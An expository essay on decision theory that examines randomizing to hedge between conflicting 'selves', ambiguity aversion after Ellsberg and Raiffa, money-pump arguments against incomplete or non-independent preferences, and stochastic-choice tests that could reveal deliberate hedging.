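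Such a benefactor also has to decide who gets the good if the coin lands heads before she looks at it. Once she knows the result, assigning heads to one person is just giving that person the good. She would therefore avoid learning the result too early, and Bradley and Stefánsson see nothing irrational in that, since knowing it would defeat her purpose.

This argument is harder to make for selves. The mother's son can reasonably complain if he never had a chance, but self 2 is a utility function and can't benefit from a chance that came to nothing. The person herself might care about having given free time a real chance against money, in which case the utilities (9, 1) leave out something she values. If following the die is worth an extra r to each self, then A scores 1 + r after the die picks it, and she follows the die whenever r is more than 1, the same threshold as for the penalty. So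 she can keep to the result if she values the procedure enough, but the original hedge gives her no reason to do so.

If she doesn't value the procedure, she needs to be resolute and take A only because she planned to. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends agents with non-separable preferences against the charge that they do badly by their own standards. If an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what it ultimately cares about, we can't show that its choices over time are irrational from the outcomes alone. Gustafsson (2022), however, argues against resolute choice in a chapter of his defence of the axioms of expected utility.

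The main difficulty is that the plan has already provided its benefit by the time she has to carry it out. By her own rule, B is now the better job, and nobody will be let down if she takes it. A resolute agent can adopt a plan worth 13/3 instead of 2, which is a good reason to want to be resolute, but it is less clearly a reason to take job A when the die comes up for it.

### Raiffa's coin and Ellsberg's urn

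The order of the two steps first became controversial for agents with uncertain beliefs. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment with two urns, one holding 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions and the other holding 50 of each. Many people would rather bet on the second urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. Howard Raiffa objected the same year that they have no reason for this preference. *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) recounts his argument that a person who lets a fair coin pick the colour, red for heads and black for tails, has an even chance of winning with the first urn, the same chance the second urn offers.

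Suppose she thinks the chance of red in the first urn is somewhere between 30% and 70%, the prize is worth 1, and she judges each bet by its worst case. A bet on either colour is then worth 0.3. If she calculates the value of the coin toss separately for each colour of ball, as Raiffa did, she has a 50% chance of winning whichever colour is drawn, so the toss is worth 0.5. If she calculates it separately for each side of the coin, heads gives her the bet on red and tails the bet on black, so the toss is worth only 0.3.

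Saito considers both calculations legitimate and thinks the second makes more sense if the ball is drawn after the toss. He finds two other gaps in Raiffa's argument. Ellsberg's subjects have already been assigned a colour when they compare the urns, so they have no choice of colour to randomize. Raiffa also assumes that subjects will follow the coin, though someone with a slight preference for red might not go through with a bet on black.

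To allow for both calculations, Saito studies an agent's preferences over menus of bets and derives a formula that combines them. The agent values a menu at the highest score it can reach with any mixture, where the score is

δ × (value when averaging first) + (1 − δ) × (value when the worst case comes first).

The number δ, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the agent believes that randomizing removes the effect of uncertainty. Raiffa's argument assumes that δ is 1. An agent with δ equal to 0 never gains from flipping a coin.

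An observer can estimate δ without seeing the agent toss a coin, from how much of its winnings the agent will give up to bet on the known urn instead of the unknown one. With the numbers above, if the experimenter chooses the colour, the agent will give up as much as 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, whatever δ is. If the agent chooses the colour, it can randomize, and the amount falls to 0.2 × (1 − δ). At δ = 1 it would give up nothing, so it would seem not to mind uncertainty. Saito also proves that, of two agents who consider the same set of probabilities, the one with the higher δ has the stronger preference for randomizing and for keeping its options open.

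If the person with the job offers used this formula, her mixture would score 5/3 + (8/3)δ, which is more than B's score of 2 whenever δ is above 1/8. The best odds are still one in three. A modest weight on averaging first is therefore enough to make her want the lottery, though it does nothing to stop her changing her mind afterwards.

### Tossing before the ball is drawn

If the ball is already drawn but hidden, it is natural for a bettor to ask what the coin toss offers her for each colour. If the coin is tossed first, she holds an ordinary bet on one colour when the ball is drawn. Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey argued in 1996 that this difference matters. They showed that an agent who weights events with numbers that need not add up like probabilities can strictly prefer a mixture when the theory places the mixing after the uncertainty is settled, but not when the coin is one more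 uncertain event. Peter Klibanoff answered in 2001 that arguments of this kind rely on beliefs that don't treat the coin as independent of the urn. Imposing independence makes agents with such weights behave like expected utility maximizers, but agents who take the worst case over a set of probabilities can still be averse to uncertainty.

Saito reports two later proofs with opposing implications. Eichberger, Simon Grant and Kelsey prove that a dynamically consistent agent has no preference for randomizing. Christoph Kuzmics proves that an agent who can randomize in its head, commit to the result and believe that this removes the uncertainty will behave as if it were neutral towards uncertainty, so its choices would not reveal the caution that makes it want to randomize.

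*Random ambiguity* (Lu 2021) models whether the coin is tossed before or after the state is known. Mixing afterward can help a cautious agent, but a coin tossed beforehand is worth only the average of the bets it leads to, which is 0.3 in the example. Lu points out that someone who tosses a coin to decide between bets does so before the state is known, so they are likely to gain nothing. On this view, people's choices vary because their information and caution vary, not because they are hedging.

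Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, take an intermediate position. Their agent believes that nature chooses a scenario, which is a set of possible probabilities, before the agent moves, and picks a probability from that set afterwards. Suppose the chance of red is between 30% and 50% in one scenario and between 50% and 70% in the other. A bet on red or on black is worth 0.3, its value in the worse scenario for that bet. In either scenario, though, one bet is worth 0.3 and the other 0.5, so tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth 0.4. The coin protects the agent against the choice of scenario but not against the later choice of probability.

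Tossing a coin in advance might even make things worse. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, consider someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing and can bet on a warm day in either city. If she tosses a coin to choose the bet, she still ends up with an uncertain bet, and now the weather in two unfamiliar cities matters to her instead of one. In their model, the agent dislikes this and can narrow the range of probabilities it considers, for example by thinking harder, but doing so takes effort.

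Suppose she starts with a range of 30% to 70% for each city and can narrow it to 40% to 60% by thinking about it, at a cost of 0.05 per city. If she bets on Athens alone, she does best to think about Athens, and the bet is worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. If she lets a coin choose the city, thinking about neither city gives 0.3, thinking about one gives an average of 0.35 minus 0.05, and thinking about both gives 0.4 minus 0.1. All three options are worth 0.3, so she would rather pick a city herself than use the coin.

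The experimental evidence is less direct. Akita and Nakamura discuss a box of 100 balls, 50 of them red or blue and 50 green or purple, with both splits unknown. One bet pays 100 for red, 200 for blue, 100 for green and nothing for purple. The other pays 100 for red or blue, 200 for green and nothing for purple. If every split is possible, both bets have a worst-case expected payment of 50, so maxmin ranks them equally. But only the split between green and purple affects the second bet, and Akita and Nakamura cite a 2010 experiment by Olivier L'Haridon and Laetitia Placido that confirmed the expected preference for that bet. This suggests that people dislike bets that depend on more unknowns, although it doesn't show how they feel about coins.

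*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024) bears more closely on Raiffa's argument. When its subjects got a further explanation of the decision problem, their choices moved towards those that theories of ambiguity aversion predict. If people avoided unknown odds only because they were confused, we would expect the explanation to move their choices away from those predictions.

### When a mixture is really on the menu

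Suppose the person with the job offers expects to learn within a year whether she cares more about pay or free time. She is then like someone who tosses the coin before the ball is drawn. After she rolls the die and takes the job it picks, she will spend the year still worried that it will turn out to be the wrong one. If she already knows what she values, the roll is the only event that matters, and she has to decide whether to judge the plan before or after it.

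Bradley and Stefánsson treat fairness and uncertainty differently here. In another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. A bet on red has a known chance of one third, while a bet on black could have any chance from zero to two thirds. If the agent then learns that the ball isn't green, the chance of red could be anywhere from one third to one. The bet on red no longer has the advantage of known odds, and sticking to the earlier plan preserves nothing of value. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore give up reduction in this case. A plan that leaves the agent free to reconsider after new information isn't equivalent to a lottery accepted once and for all.

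The same reasoning applies to someone who sees the die only as a hedge between her selves, because the hedge disappears once the die lands. Before she counts a mixture as an option, she should therefore check who will control the choice after the draw. The worker who fills in a form asking her employer to apply the unequal split with probability 5/12 has chosen a mixture, because the employer will carry out the result. The person at her kitchen table, who can still call either employer and has no commitment to follow the die, can choose only A or B, and under the maxmin rule she should take B.

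## Can an agent who randomizes be led into a sure loss?

After each roll of the die, the person with two job offers would pay to roll again, which looks like a way to lose money for nothing. Philosophers and economists often use such losses to test whether preferences are rational. A money pump is a sequence of choices, each acceptable to the agent when she makes it, that leaves her worse off than if she had turned down every offer. The loss may be certain or occur only with some probability.

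Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), begins with a professor in 1955 who prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. The professor holds A and pays the dean 20 dollars for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, and so ends up with the original contract and 60 dollars less. Gustafsson counts such a loss against an agent's preferences only if the agent knew the whole series of offers in advance, since anyone can lose to someone better informed. He doesn't mind if the offers are unlikely, because he thinks a person's rationality shouldn't depend on which situations she happens to meet.

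### Swapping options that can't be compared

Unlike the professor's preferences, the worker's don't go round in a circle, but she can lose money in a similar way. Suppose she is due to get split A+, the slightly improved version of A. Her employer offers to replace it with the even split, B, and then to replace B with A. Under the unanimity rule she can't compare B with either of the others, so neither swap goes against her preferences. If she accepts both, she ends up with A, which both her selves rank below A+.

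This pump allows a loss but doesn't force one, since she could just as well keep A+ or stop at B. It relies on the pattern behind the small-improvement test. If she were indifferent between A+ and B, she would refuse the second swap.

The fairness self favours the first swap, the money self favours the second, and both think making both swaps is a mistake. Gustafsson discusses an example with this structure from Wlodek Rabinowicz, who concluded that a sequence of choices can be irrational even when no single choice in it is. Gustafsson disagrees. He argues that if the worker does nothing wrong at any moment, a ban on the whole sequence never guides her, because she can only make one choice at a time.

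He thinks the mistake is the first swap. Once she has B, she has no reason to refuse A, so giving up A+ could leave her with something worse, and it can't get her anything she prefers to A+. An agent with foresight should therefore keep A+, and the pump fails.

But then someone can exploit the precaution. Suppose the person with two job offers decides by unanimity alone, and a small fee slightly lowers each self's utility. She holds job A and knows that she will get up to four offers, in this order. The series ends as soon as she accepts one.

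| Offer | What she gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Job A, less one fee |
| 2 | Job A, less two fees |
| 3 | Job B |
| 4 | Job B, less one fee |

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps A and pays nothing. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, since she can't compare A with B less a fee. At the third, refusing could leave her with B less a fee, which is worse than B, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B. So she would accept B as a precaution. The second offer is then a choice between A less two fees and B, and again she might accept or refuse. At the first, refusing could leave her with A less two fees and couldn't get her anything she prefers to A less one fee. So she accepts the first offer and pays a fee to keep a job she already had. This time the loss is certain, and Gustafsson considers it forced.

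The argument depends on the precaution. If she is sure that she would keep A at the fourth offer, she seems to have no reason to fear getting there. Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution doesn't depend on what she predicts. To escape it, she would have to hold that going back on her intended choice at the fourth offer would be irrational. That conflicts with an assumption he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which only what can still happen bears on what it is rational to choose now. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they need substantive assumptions that might be false. A person with incomplete preferences has good reason to question Separability.

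### Letting past options count

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a rule for doing without it. At each point the agent considers the plans that are still open and acceptable to her, and rules out any that is worse than another plan she could have followed earlier. The rule only breaks ties, including those between options she can't compare, so it never requires her to choose something she likes less than another available option.

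Under this rule the worker may swap A+ for B, but she may not then swap B for A, because she could have had A+. The rule also protects the other agent in the four offers. At the start, every available outcome except keeping A and taking B is worse than some other available outcome. She therefore refuses the first two offers, and if she refuses the third as well, she has to keep A.

The rule also prevents missed gains. Suppose the worker holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+. If she follows Bewley's assumption of inertia and moves only when every self agrees, she refuses B and never gets A+. Under Petersen's rule she compares whole plans, sees that keeping A is worse than ending up with A+, and finishes with either B or A+.

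Petersen proves that agents using the rule avoid such losses whether they re-plan as they go or predict their own later choices. For agents who only re-plan, the proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. Gustafsson would object that once the worker has B, having passed up A+ is a sunk cost. Their main disagreement is whether passed-up options can matter. Incomplete preferences are safe if they can, but precaution is harder to resist if they can't.

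Another objection is that the rule effectively makes preferences complete. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that an agent using the rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had a full ranking. This worries Petersen because one proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down relies on their preferences staying incomplete. He answers that we can't tell from the path an agent takes which other paths it would have accepted. Once a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

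### The second swap under maxmin

An agent that completes its preferences with the maxmin rule doesn't need to keep track of past options to avoid these pumps. The worker's splits A+, B and A score 21, 50 and 20. If she starts with A+, she accepts B and then refuses A. She would willingly make both swaps only if B scored at least as high as A+ and A at least as high as B, which is impossible because A scores below A+.

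The same is true whenever the final option is worse for every self than the first. But if it is worse only for a self that isn't worst off, ties can still lead to a loss. Options worth (9, 1), (1, 6) and (8.9, 1) all score 1, so an agent who accepts swaps between tied options could move from the first to the second to the third, leaving self 1 worse off by 0.1. Lexicographic maximin prevents this because it ranks the first option highest, so the agent never gives it up.

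Money pumps of this kind are therefore an argument against leaving preferences incomplete only for agents that ignore the options they have already turned down. They are not an argument against completing preferences cautiously, or against hedging.

### Tossing a coin for lack of a preference

Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. selection*, shows that an agent who always randomizes between options it can't compare, as many people would advise, may face a chain of decisions that ends in monetary losses. It could avoid these losses by deliberately selecting one of the options. Randomizing between equally good options costs nothing.

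An example, which is not Danan's, shows how such losses can arise. Suppose the person with two job offers ranks options by unanimity alone and tosses a fair coin whenever she can't compare two of them. The coin gives her one of the jobs. The next day someone offers to swap it for the other job, for a fee that lowers each self's utility by 0.1. She can't compare her current job with the other job minus the fee, so she tosses again.

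She has an even chance of each job both before the offer and after the second toss. But half the time she has paid the fee, so each self's expected utility has fallen by 0.05. A single offer therefore exposes her to a possible loss, but not a sure one. If the offer is repeated every day, the chance that she has paid nothing halves each time. After ten days that chance is less than one in a thousand, and she has paid five fees on average.

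The example works only if the fee is too small to settle the comparison and she treats each offer as a new decision, without looking ahead or regarding the first toss as final. If she found the jobs equally good, even a tiny fee would make her refuse to swap. She would also lose nothing if she deliberately kept whichever job she had.

An agent who selects deliberately can still be led into a sure loss. If she first selects B over A and then A less a fee over B, she loses for certain, as in the original pump. To avoid this, her selections must be consistent with each other, and one way to ensure that is to follow a complete ranking.

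An agent following maxmin has such a ranking, so Danan's result doesn't directly apply to her. She scores job A at 1 and job B at 2. If the coin gives her A, she pays 0.1 to move to B, which then scores 1.9. If it gives her B, she keeps it. She pays at most once, and only for something she ranks higher, and she has no reason to use a coin to decide.

The maxmin agent tosses a coin only when the mixture scores higher than everything else on the menu. Danan's result is a good reason not to routinely settle hard comparisons by tossing a coin, but this agent doesn't use coins for that purpose. Her problem is that she would still rank a new mixture first after the coin has landed.

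### Paying for another roll

Suppose a friend will roll the die and accept the resulting job on the agent's behalf. The first roll is free and gives A with probability 1/3. Before the friend sends the letter, the agent can buy another roll with the same odds for a fee that lowers each self's utility by 1.

A new roll is worth 13/3, or 10/3 after the fee. Job A is worth 1 and job B is worth 2, so she pays for a new roll whichever job the die has picked. After the next result, she is in the same position, minus the fee. The fees she has already paid lower both selves' utilities equally, so they don't affect the comparison, and if she considers only the next roll, she will pay again every time.

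Each new roll gives her the same odds she had for free. At first she may feel that she has gained something, since a second roll can replace job A with job B. But after eight fees, self 1 has at most 1 and self 2 has at most −2. Without fees, self 1 would have had at least 2 and self 2 at least 1, whichever job she got. Both selves are therefore worse off than they would have been with either job, so the loss is certain.

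Commitment stops this. If her friend refuses to roll twice, she gets her hedge and pays nothing. A cap on the number of rolls only limits the loss, because a short-sighted agent will buy every roll allowed.

An agent who foresees her later choices can still lose money this way. Suppose she can buy only one extra roll. She knows that she will want it after the free roll, whatever the result, and that nothing will stop her buying it. The free roll is therefore worth 10/3 to her, which is still better than taking B outright. So she rolls, pays the fee of 1 and rolls again, though the second roll only gives her the same odds she had before the first.

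Working backwards in the same way gives her choices when more rolls are for sale.

| Extra rolls for sale | What she does after the free roll | Maxmin value before it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps the result | 4.33 |
| 1 | Buys the roll | 3.33 |
| 2 | Buys both | 2.33 |
| 3 | Keeps B, but after A buys all three | 1.78 |
| 4 | Keeps the result | 4.33 |

With three rolls for sale, she would rather take B outright than start rolling. With four, she sees that buying one would leave her with three for sale, a position worth only 0.78 after the fee. Either job is worth more, so she buys nothing and keeps the whole value of the hedge. With more rolls for sale the pattern repeats, and she never pays more than three fees. So foresight rules out an endless series of payments, but whether she pays at all depends on how many rolls are for sale.

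If there is no limit, she has no last roll to reason back from. She should buy the next roll if she expects to stop after it, but she should stop now if she expects to go on buying forever. She would also do better to depart from a plan to buy only after A, or only after B, so she can't settle on any fixed policy and expect to keep to it.

The endless version of this pump is therefore an objection only to short-sighted choice. The version with a single extra roll is harder to dismiss, because the agent has complete preferences and knows exactly what is coming, yet still pays for something she had for free.

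### Paying to be bound

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) construct a pump that doesn't need repeated tosses. Their target is an agent that has complete preferences and cares whether the odds are known. They prove that such an agent will sometimes prefer X to Y now while knowing that it will find Y at least as good as X whatever it is about to learn. They then show how to exploit this reversal.

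The second step doesn't depend on where the reversal comes from, and the person with the job offers does reverse her preference. Before the roll she prefers following the die to taking B, but afterwards she will find B at least as good as whichever job the die picks.

To turn this into a pump, suppose that following the die carries a charge of 0.1 to each self, which is refunded if she takes B directly. Before the roll, she can pay a further 1 to make the result binding. If she doesn't pay, she will see the result and then choose between following it and taking B. Following it would then be worth 0.9 or 1.9 and taking B would be worth 2, so she knows she would take B either way. Paying to be bound is worth 4.33 − 1.1, or about 3.23, so she pays. If she had paid nothing and followed the die, she would have ended up with the same job as she does by paying, whichever way it fell, and each self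 would have had 1 more. She incurs this sure loss because she foresees that she would take B if she weren't bound.

A simpler version works against a short-sighted agent. Suppose she holds B plus a bonus of 0.5 to each self. Together these are worth 2.5 to her, and she can exchange them for the roll at the same small charge. The roll is worth 4.23, so she accepts. After either result she prefers plain B and takes it, so she ends up with the job she started with but has lost the bonus.

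The reversal can happen even when neither option is better than the other. In Ong and Qiu's first example, accepting the unfair offer ties with rejecting it, so the receiver can follow her coin toss. But if following the coin carries a charge of 0.1 that she gets back by accepting outright, she will accept outright however the coin lands. She would therefore pay before the toss to be bound to follow it.

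This is possible because the agent's preferences violate independence. In Gustafsson's weak version of that axiom, an agent who prefers X to Y must not also prefer a lottery between Y and Z to the same lottery between X and Z. The person with the job offers violates it. She prefers B to A, but she also prefers a lottery with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B to B itself, which is the same lottery with B in place of A. Gustafsson has a money-pump argument for this version too, and he thinks it needs weaker assumptions than his argument against the preferences in the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes. Completing her preferences with maxmin therefore protects her from the money pumps that exploit incompleteness but exposes her to those that exploit violations of independence.

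She could reply that she wasn't foolish to pay. People pay for locks and automatic savings plans because they don't trust their later choices, and following the die for free was never open to her if she knew that she wouldn't do it. Gustafsson considers a similar defence of the professor with circular preferences. He answers that the agent's own preferences put the better plan out of reach, and the argument is about those preferences. This is a fair answer, but it shows only that she pays because of how she ranks options. The conclusion that this ranking is irrational also requires the premise that a rational agent never needs to pay for self-control. Elga and Gustafsson themselves acknowledge that the step from exploitable to irrational faces many objections.

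A resolute agent avoids the charge by refusing to pay and then following the die. For anyone else, the value of the hedge depends on the cost of being bound to the die's result. The person with the job offers would pay up to 7/3 to have someone make her follow the die, and at that price the hedge is no better for her than taking job B.

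## What pattern of choices would reveal an agent who hedges between selves?

If a person faces the same menu many times, an observer can record how often she picks each option, even though the observer can't see her selves and may not see her toss a coin. Economists call such records stochastic choice data. A stochastic choice function assigns a probability to each option in a menu, and the probabilities for each menu add up to 1. Here they describe one person choosing repeatedly from the same menu, not many people who each choose once.

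An experimenter can also supply the commitment that the person with two job offers lacked. Suppose he asks her three times to choose between jobs A and B, then picks one of her answers at random and gives her that job. If she answers A once and B twice, she gets A with probability 1/3, which is her best mixture, without having to randomize herself.

People's answers vary even when they get no feedback and so can't learn by trying different options. There are three main explanations. In random utility models, a person's tastes change at random, and she maximizes whichever utility function she has when she chooses. In models of error, her tastes are stable but she sometimes fails to pick the best option. The third explanation, which Mark Machina suggested in 1985, is that she may vary her answers on purpose, because if her ranking of lotteries is convex, she may prefer a mixture to any single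 option.

Any of these could explain why someone picks job A a third of the time. To tell them apart, the observer has to change the menu.

### Choosing a mixture on purpose

In *Deliberately Stochastic* (2019), Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues ask which stochastic choice functions could come from someone who randomizes deliberately. The options are lotteries over money. Combining a person's choice probabilities on a menu with these lotteries gives one overall lottery. If she can randomize as she likes, she can get any mixture of the options, so the observer can treat the overall lottery as her choice from all those mixtures.

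The main axiom, Rational Mixing, constrains her choices across two or more menus. If her result on menu 2 was also available as a mixture on menu 1, then no mixture on menu 2 may dominate her result on menu 1. One lottery dominates another if it gives, for every sum of money, at least as high a chance of exceeding it, and for some sum a higher chance. Likewise, in any chain of menus where each menu's result was available as a mixture on the menu before it, no mixture on the last menu may dominate her result on the first.

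For example, suppose someone always takes 40 dollars over a particular gamble, and always takes the same gamble over 41 dollars. She has treated 40 dollars as at least as good as the gamble, and the gamble as at least as good as 41 dollars. Since 41 dollars dominates 40, she violates the axiom.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a stochastic choice function satisfies Rational Mixing exactly when there is a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that meets two conditions. The ranking must respect dominance, and it must place the lottery that the person's choices produce on each menu at least as high as every mixture available there. To build the ranking, they chain together the comparisons her choices reveal. The axiom ensures that these chains never contradict dominance, so they can always be extended to a complete ranking.

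Someone can pass this test without hedging. An expected utility maximizer who randomizes only between tied options passes, and so does someone who never randomizes because she dislikes it. The axiom also assumes reduction. Someone who instead judges each job after the roll will pick B every time, however much her selves disagree.

### When an option disappears

A sharper test uses regularity, the property that removing an option from a menu never lowers the probability of choosing any other. Random utility models always satisfy it, because if the self in charge likes job A best, it still does when another job is removed.

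Suppose instead that the agent is a hedger with three job offers. Job A gives her two selves (9, 1), job B gives them (2, 6), and job C, a compromise, gives them (4.2, 4.2). C gives each self slightly less than her best mixture of A and B, so she takes A with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3 and never C. (The theorem about Rational Mixing concerns money, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that it extends to any outcomes with a natural dominance relation.)

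If the employer withdraws job B, she has to choose between A and C. Taking A with probability t and C otherwise gives self 2 an expected utility of 4.2 − 3.2t, and self 2 is the worst-off self for every t above zero. She therefore takes C for certain, and the probability of A falls from 1/3 to 0. If A is withdrawn instead, she again takes C for certain, and the probability of B falls from 2/3 to 0.

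Now suppose that each of her two selves is equally likely to make any given choice. Self 1 ranks the jobs A, C, B and self 2 ranks them B, C, A. With all three on offer, she picks A half the time and B half the time. Without B, self 1 still picks A and self 2 picks C, so the probability of A stays at 1/2.

The hedger gives up A because it was useful to her only alongside B, which made up for its poor result for self 2. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally. Suppose a person's choices come from a continuous ranking of the kind described above. Then the following are equivalent:

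- She randomizes between some pair of options, and still does so when either becomes slightly worse.
- She strictly prefers some mixture to both of its components.
- She violates regularity on some menus, however she breaks ties.

The first condition rules out someone who randomizes only because two options tie, since making either one slightly worse would break the tie. The proof uses the same idea as the job example. It starts with two options that have a mixture better than either, and adds a third option slightly worse than the best mixture. She ignores the third option while both of the others are available, but nearly always chooses it once either is gone. In the job example, the third option doesn't have to be close to the best mixture. Any compromise that gives both selves the same utility, between 2 and 13/3, makes her drop the remaining job once the other is gone.

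So random utility and deliberate randomization can explain the same behaviour only if the person randomizes only when she is indifferent. An observer who sees a clear violation of regularity can rule out random utility, and he doesn't need many observations to do so. If the probability of A were still at least 1/3 after B disappeared, and her choices were independent, the chance that she would never pick A in ten choices between A and C would be less than 2%.

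Regularity can also fail for reasons unrelated to this kind of hedge. Adding job D made A more likely when the agent scored each self from 0 to 1, and adding job E did so when she minimized her largest regret. She never took D or E, but removing them would make A less likely again, which violates regularity. A person with one fixed ranking of mixtures doesn't react to losing an option she never takes, except perhaps when there are ties. For example, our hedger still takes A with probability 1/3 if C disappears. So the observer should check that the probability of A falls when the agent loses an option she was using and stays the same when she loses one she wasn't.

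The job example also shows how hedging differs from error. On its own, C has a maxmin value of 4.2, compared with 2 and 1 for the other two jobs. If she were aiming for the best single job and sometimes made mistakes, we would expect her to pick C most often, but the hedger never picks it when all three are available.

### Randomizing deliberately without violating regularity

Not every theory of deliberate randomization conflicts with regularity. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a person who chooses her probabilities p(z) to maximize

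Σ [u(z)p(z) − c(p(z))],

where the sum runs over the options on the menu, u is a single utility function, and c is a strictly convex cost. They call this additive perturbed utility. Because the cost rises faster and faster as a probability grows, she has a reason to spread her choices. One possible cost is the effort of making sure that she picks the option she intends to.

Suppose u is 3 for job A, 5 for B and 0 for C, and the cost of choosing a job with probability p is 3p². With all three jobs on offer, she takes A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, as the hedger does. At those probabilities, the marginal value of more probability is 3 − 6 × 1/3 = 1 on A and 5 − 6 × 2/3 = 1 on B, but only 0 on C. If B disappears, she takes A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. Her probability of taking A rises, whereas the hedger's fell to 0.

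The condition that determined these numbers also explains why regularity holds in general. At her best choice, an extra bit of probability is worth the same on every option she uses. Suppose removing an option made her pick one of the others less often. Extra probability on that one would then be worth more, so to keep the values equal she would have to pick all the remaining options less often. But their probabilities must still add up to 1, so they can't all fall.

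Fudenberg and colleagues also show that this person can be understood as cautious about her own tastes. Suppose the utility of each option is u(z) plus an unknown amount, and an imagined adversary chooses these amounts to make her as badly off as possible. The adversary incurs a penalty for lowering them, so it lowers them most for the options she picks most often. She protects herself by not choosing any one option too often. This resembles the hedger's reasoning, and the hedger faces a similar adversary.

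The difference is that this adversary treats each option separately, so any option can serve as a partner for A. The hedger's adversary has to pick a self, and each self links the options together. Self 2 makes A look bad but B look good, which is why B is a useful partner for A and C isn't. A violation of regularity therefore indicates more than a general taste for variety. (It doesn't rule out every version of perturbed utility. Fudenberg and colleagues mention more general versions, in which the cost depends on the option or the menu, that can accommodate violations.)

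If the observer finds no violation with only three options, he can't tell additive perturbed utility from random utility. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an older result that a random utility model can produce any choice probabilities over three options that satisfy regularity. They also give an example with four options that no random utility model can produce.

### Indifference, indecisiveness and experimentation

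Someone might also pick different jobs because she can't compare them and doesn't care how she chooses. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) provide tests for this and two other simple explanations in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. They leave deliberate randomization aside, but their tests help distinguish hedging from these explanations.

A person passes the test for indifference if, under some complete ranking, the options she picks with positive probability from each menu are exactly the best ones on it. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that this is equivalent to two conditions. First, if she sometimes picks an option from a menu, she must still sometimes pick it when other options are removed. Second, if she sometimes picks x over y when only those two are available, and sometimes picks y from a larger menu that contains x, she must sometimes pick x from that menu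 too.

The test for indecisiveness allows the ranking to be incomplete. The options she sometimes picks must be exactly those that nothing else on the menu strictly beats. The first condition stays the same, but the second is weaker. It requires her to pick x from the larger menu only if she sometimes picks x in a pairwise choice against each option she picks from that menu.

The small-improvement test distinguishes indecisiveness from indifference. Suppose the worker who has to share a bonus decides by unanimity and picks at random when she can't compare her options. She always takes A+ over A, and she sometimes takes A over the even split, B. With all three on offer, she sometimes picks B but never A, because A+ is better than A. She is therefore indecisive rather than indifferent, because her choices violate the second condition for indifference but not the weaker condition. They don't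 violate the weaker condition because she never picks A when A+ is available.

The third test, for experimentation, is whether a person could be following a complete ranking while occasionally trying something worse. The options she picks most often from a menu must be the best on it, and she must never pick a worse option more often than a better one. If she picks one option more often than another on every menu that includes both, ignoring menus where she never picks the second, then the first must also rank higher.

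The hedger with three jobs fails all of these tests. She sometimes picks A from A, B and C but never from A and C alone, which violates the condition the first two tests share. She also can't be experimenting. She picks A more often than C when all three jobs are available, and always picks C over B when only those two are, which together imply that A is at least as good as B. But she picks B more often than A whenever both are available, which implies that B is better.

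The table compares her with the other people considered here. The last row describes someone who decides by unanimity and picks with equal probability among any jobs she can't compare.

| | Probability of A from A and B | From A, B and C | From A and C | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedger | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | None |
| Random utility, equally likely selves | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Experimentation |
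| Additive perturbed utility | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/4 | Experimentation |
| Random pick among incomparable jobs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | All three |

The hedger fails the test for indecisiveness even though her selves disagree about every pair of jobs. The test is meant to identify people who randomize because they have no ranking to follow. The hedger has completed her preferences, and she randomizes because of how she completed them. The person in the last row leaves her preferences incomplete and sometimes takes C, because no other job beats it.

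Ok and Tserenjigmid stress that passing a test doesn't prove the explanation right. Anyone who gives every option on every menu some chance of being chosen passes the first two tests, even if she picks one option over another 99 times out of 100. These two tests also depend on whether a probability is exactly zero, and Fudenberg and colleagues note, citing Daniel McFadden, that no amount of data can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. The drop in the probability of A from 1/3 to 0 is easier to detect, because a drop to 0.05 would also violate regularity.

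### Hedging and the certainty effect

A violation of regularity suggests that the person prefers some mixtures to their components, but it doesn't show that she has several selves or judges options by the worst-off one. For choices over money, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues add assumptions that lead to cautious expected utility, which values a lottery at the lowest certainty equivalent among the selves.

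The key assumption concerns choices in which the agent doesn't randomize. Suppose she always picks a lottery p over a sure sum x. If we reduce x slightly and mix each option with the same third lottery, she must always pick the mixture that contains p. If she picks p even when the alternative is certain, she should have at least as much reason to pick it when the alternative is uncertain too. This assumption resembles negative certainty independence, but it applies only to observed choices, and only to those in which she always picks the same option.

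Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that this assumption, Rational Mixing, continuity and aversion to risk together are equivalent to what they call cautious stochastic choice. The person acts as if she had a set of selves, each with an increasing and concave utility function for money, and on each menu she chooses the mixture whose lowest certainty equivalent is highest. (The set must also be compact, which ensures that one of the selves actually gives the lowest value.)

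In the earlier choice between gambles P and Q, the person's best mixture took P with probability 3/23, so an observer would see her pick P in about 13% of her choices. (Q pays 50 dollars with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, and is worth 45 dollars to self 1 and 42 to self 2.)

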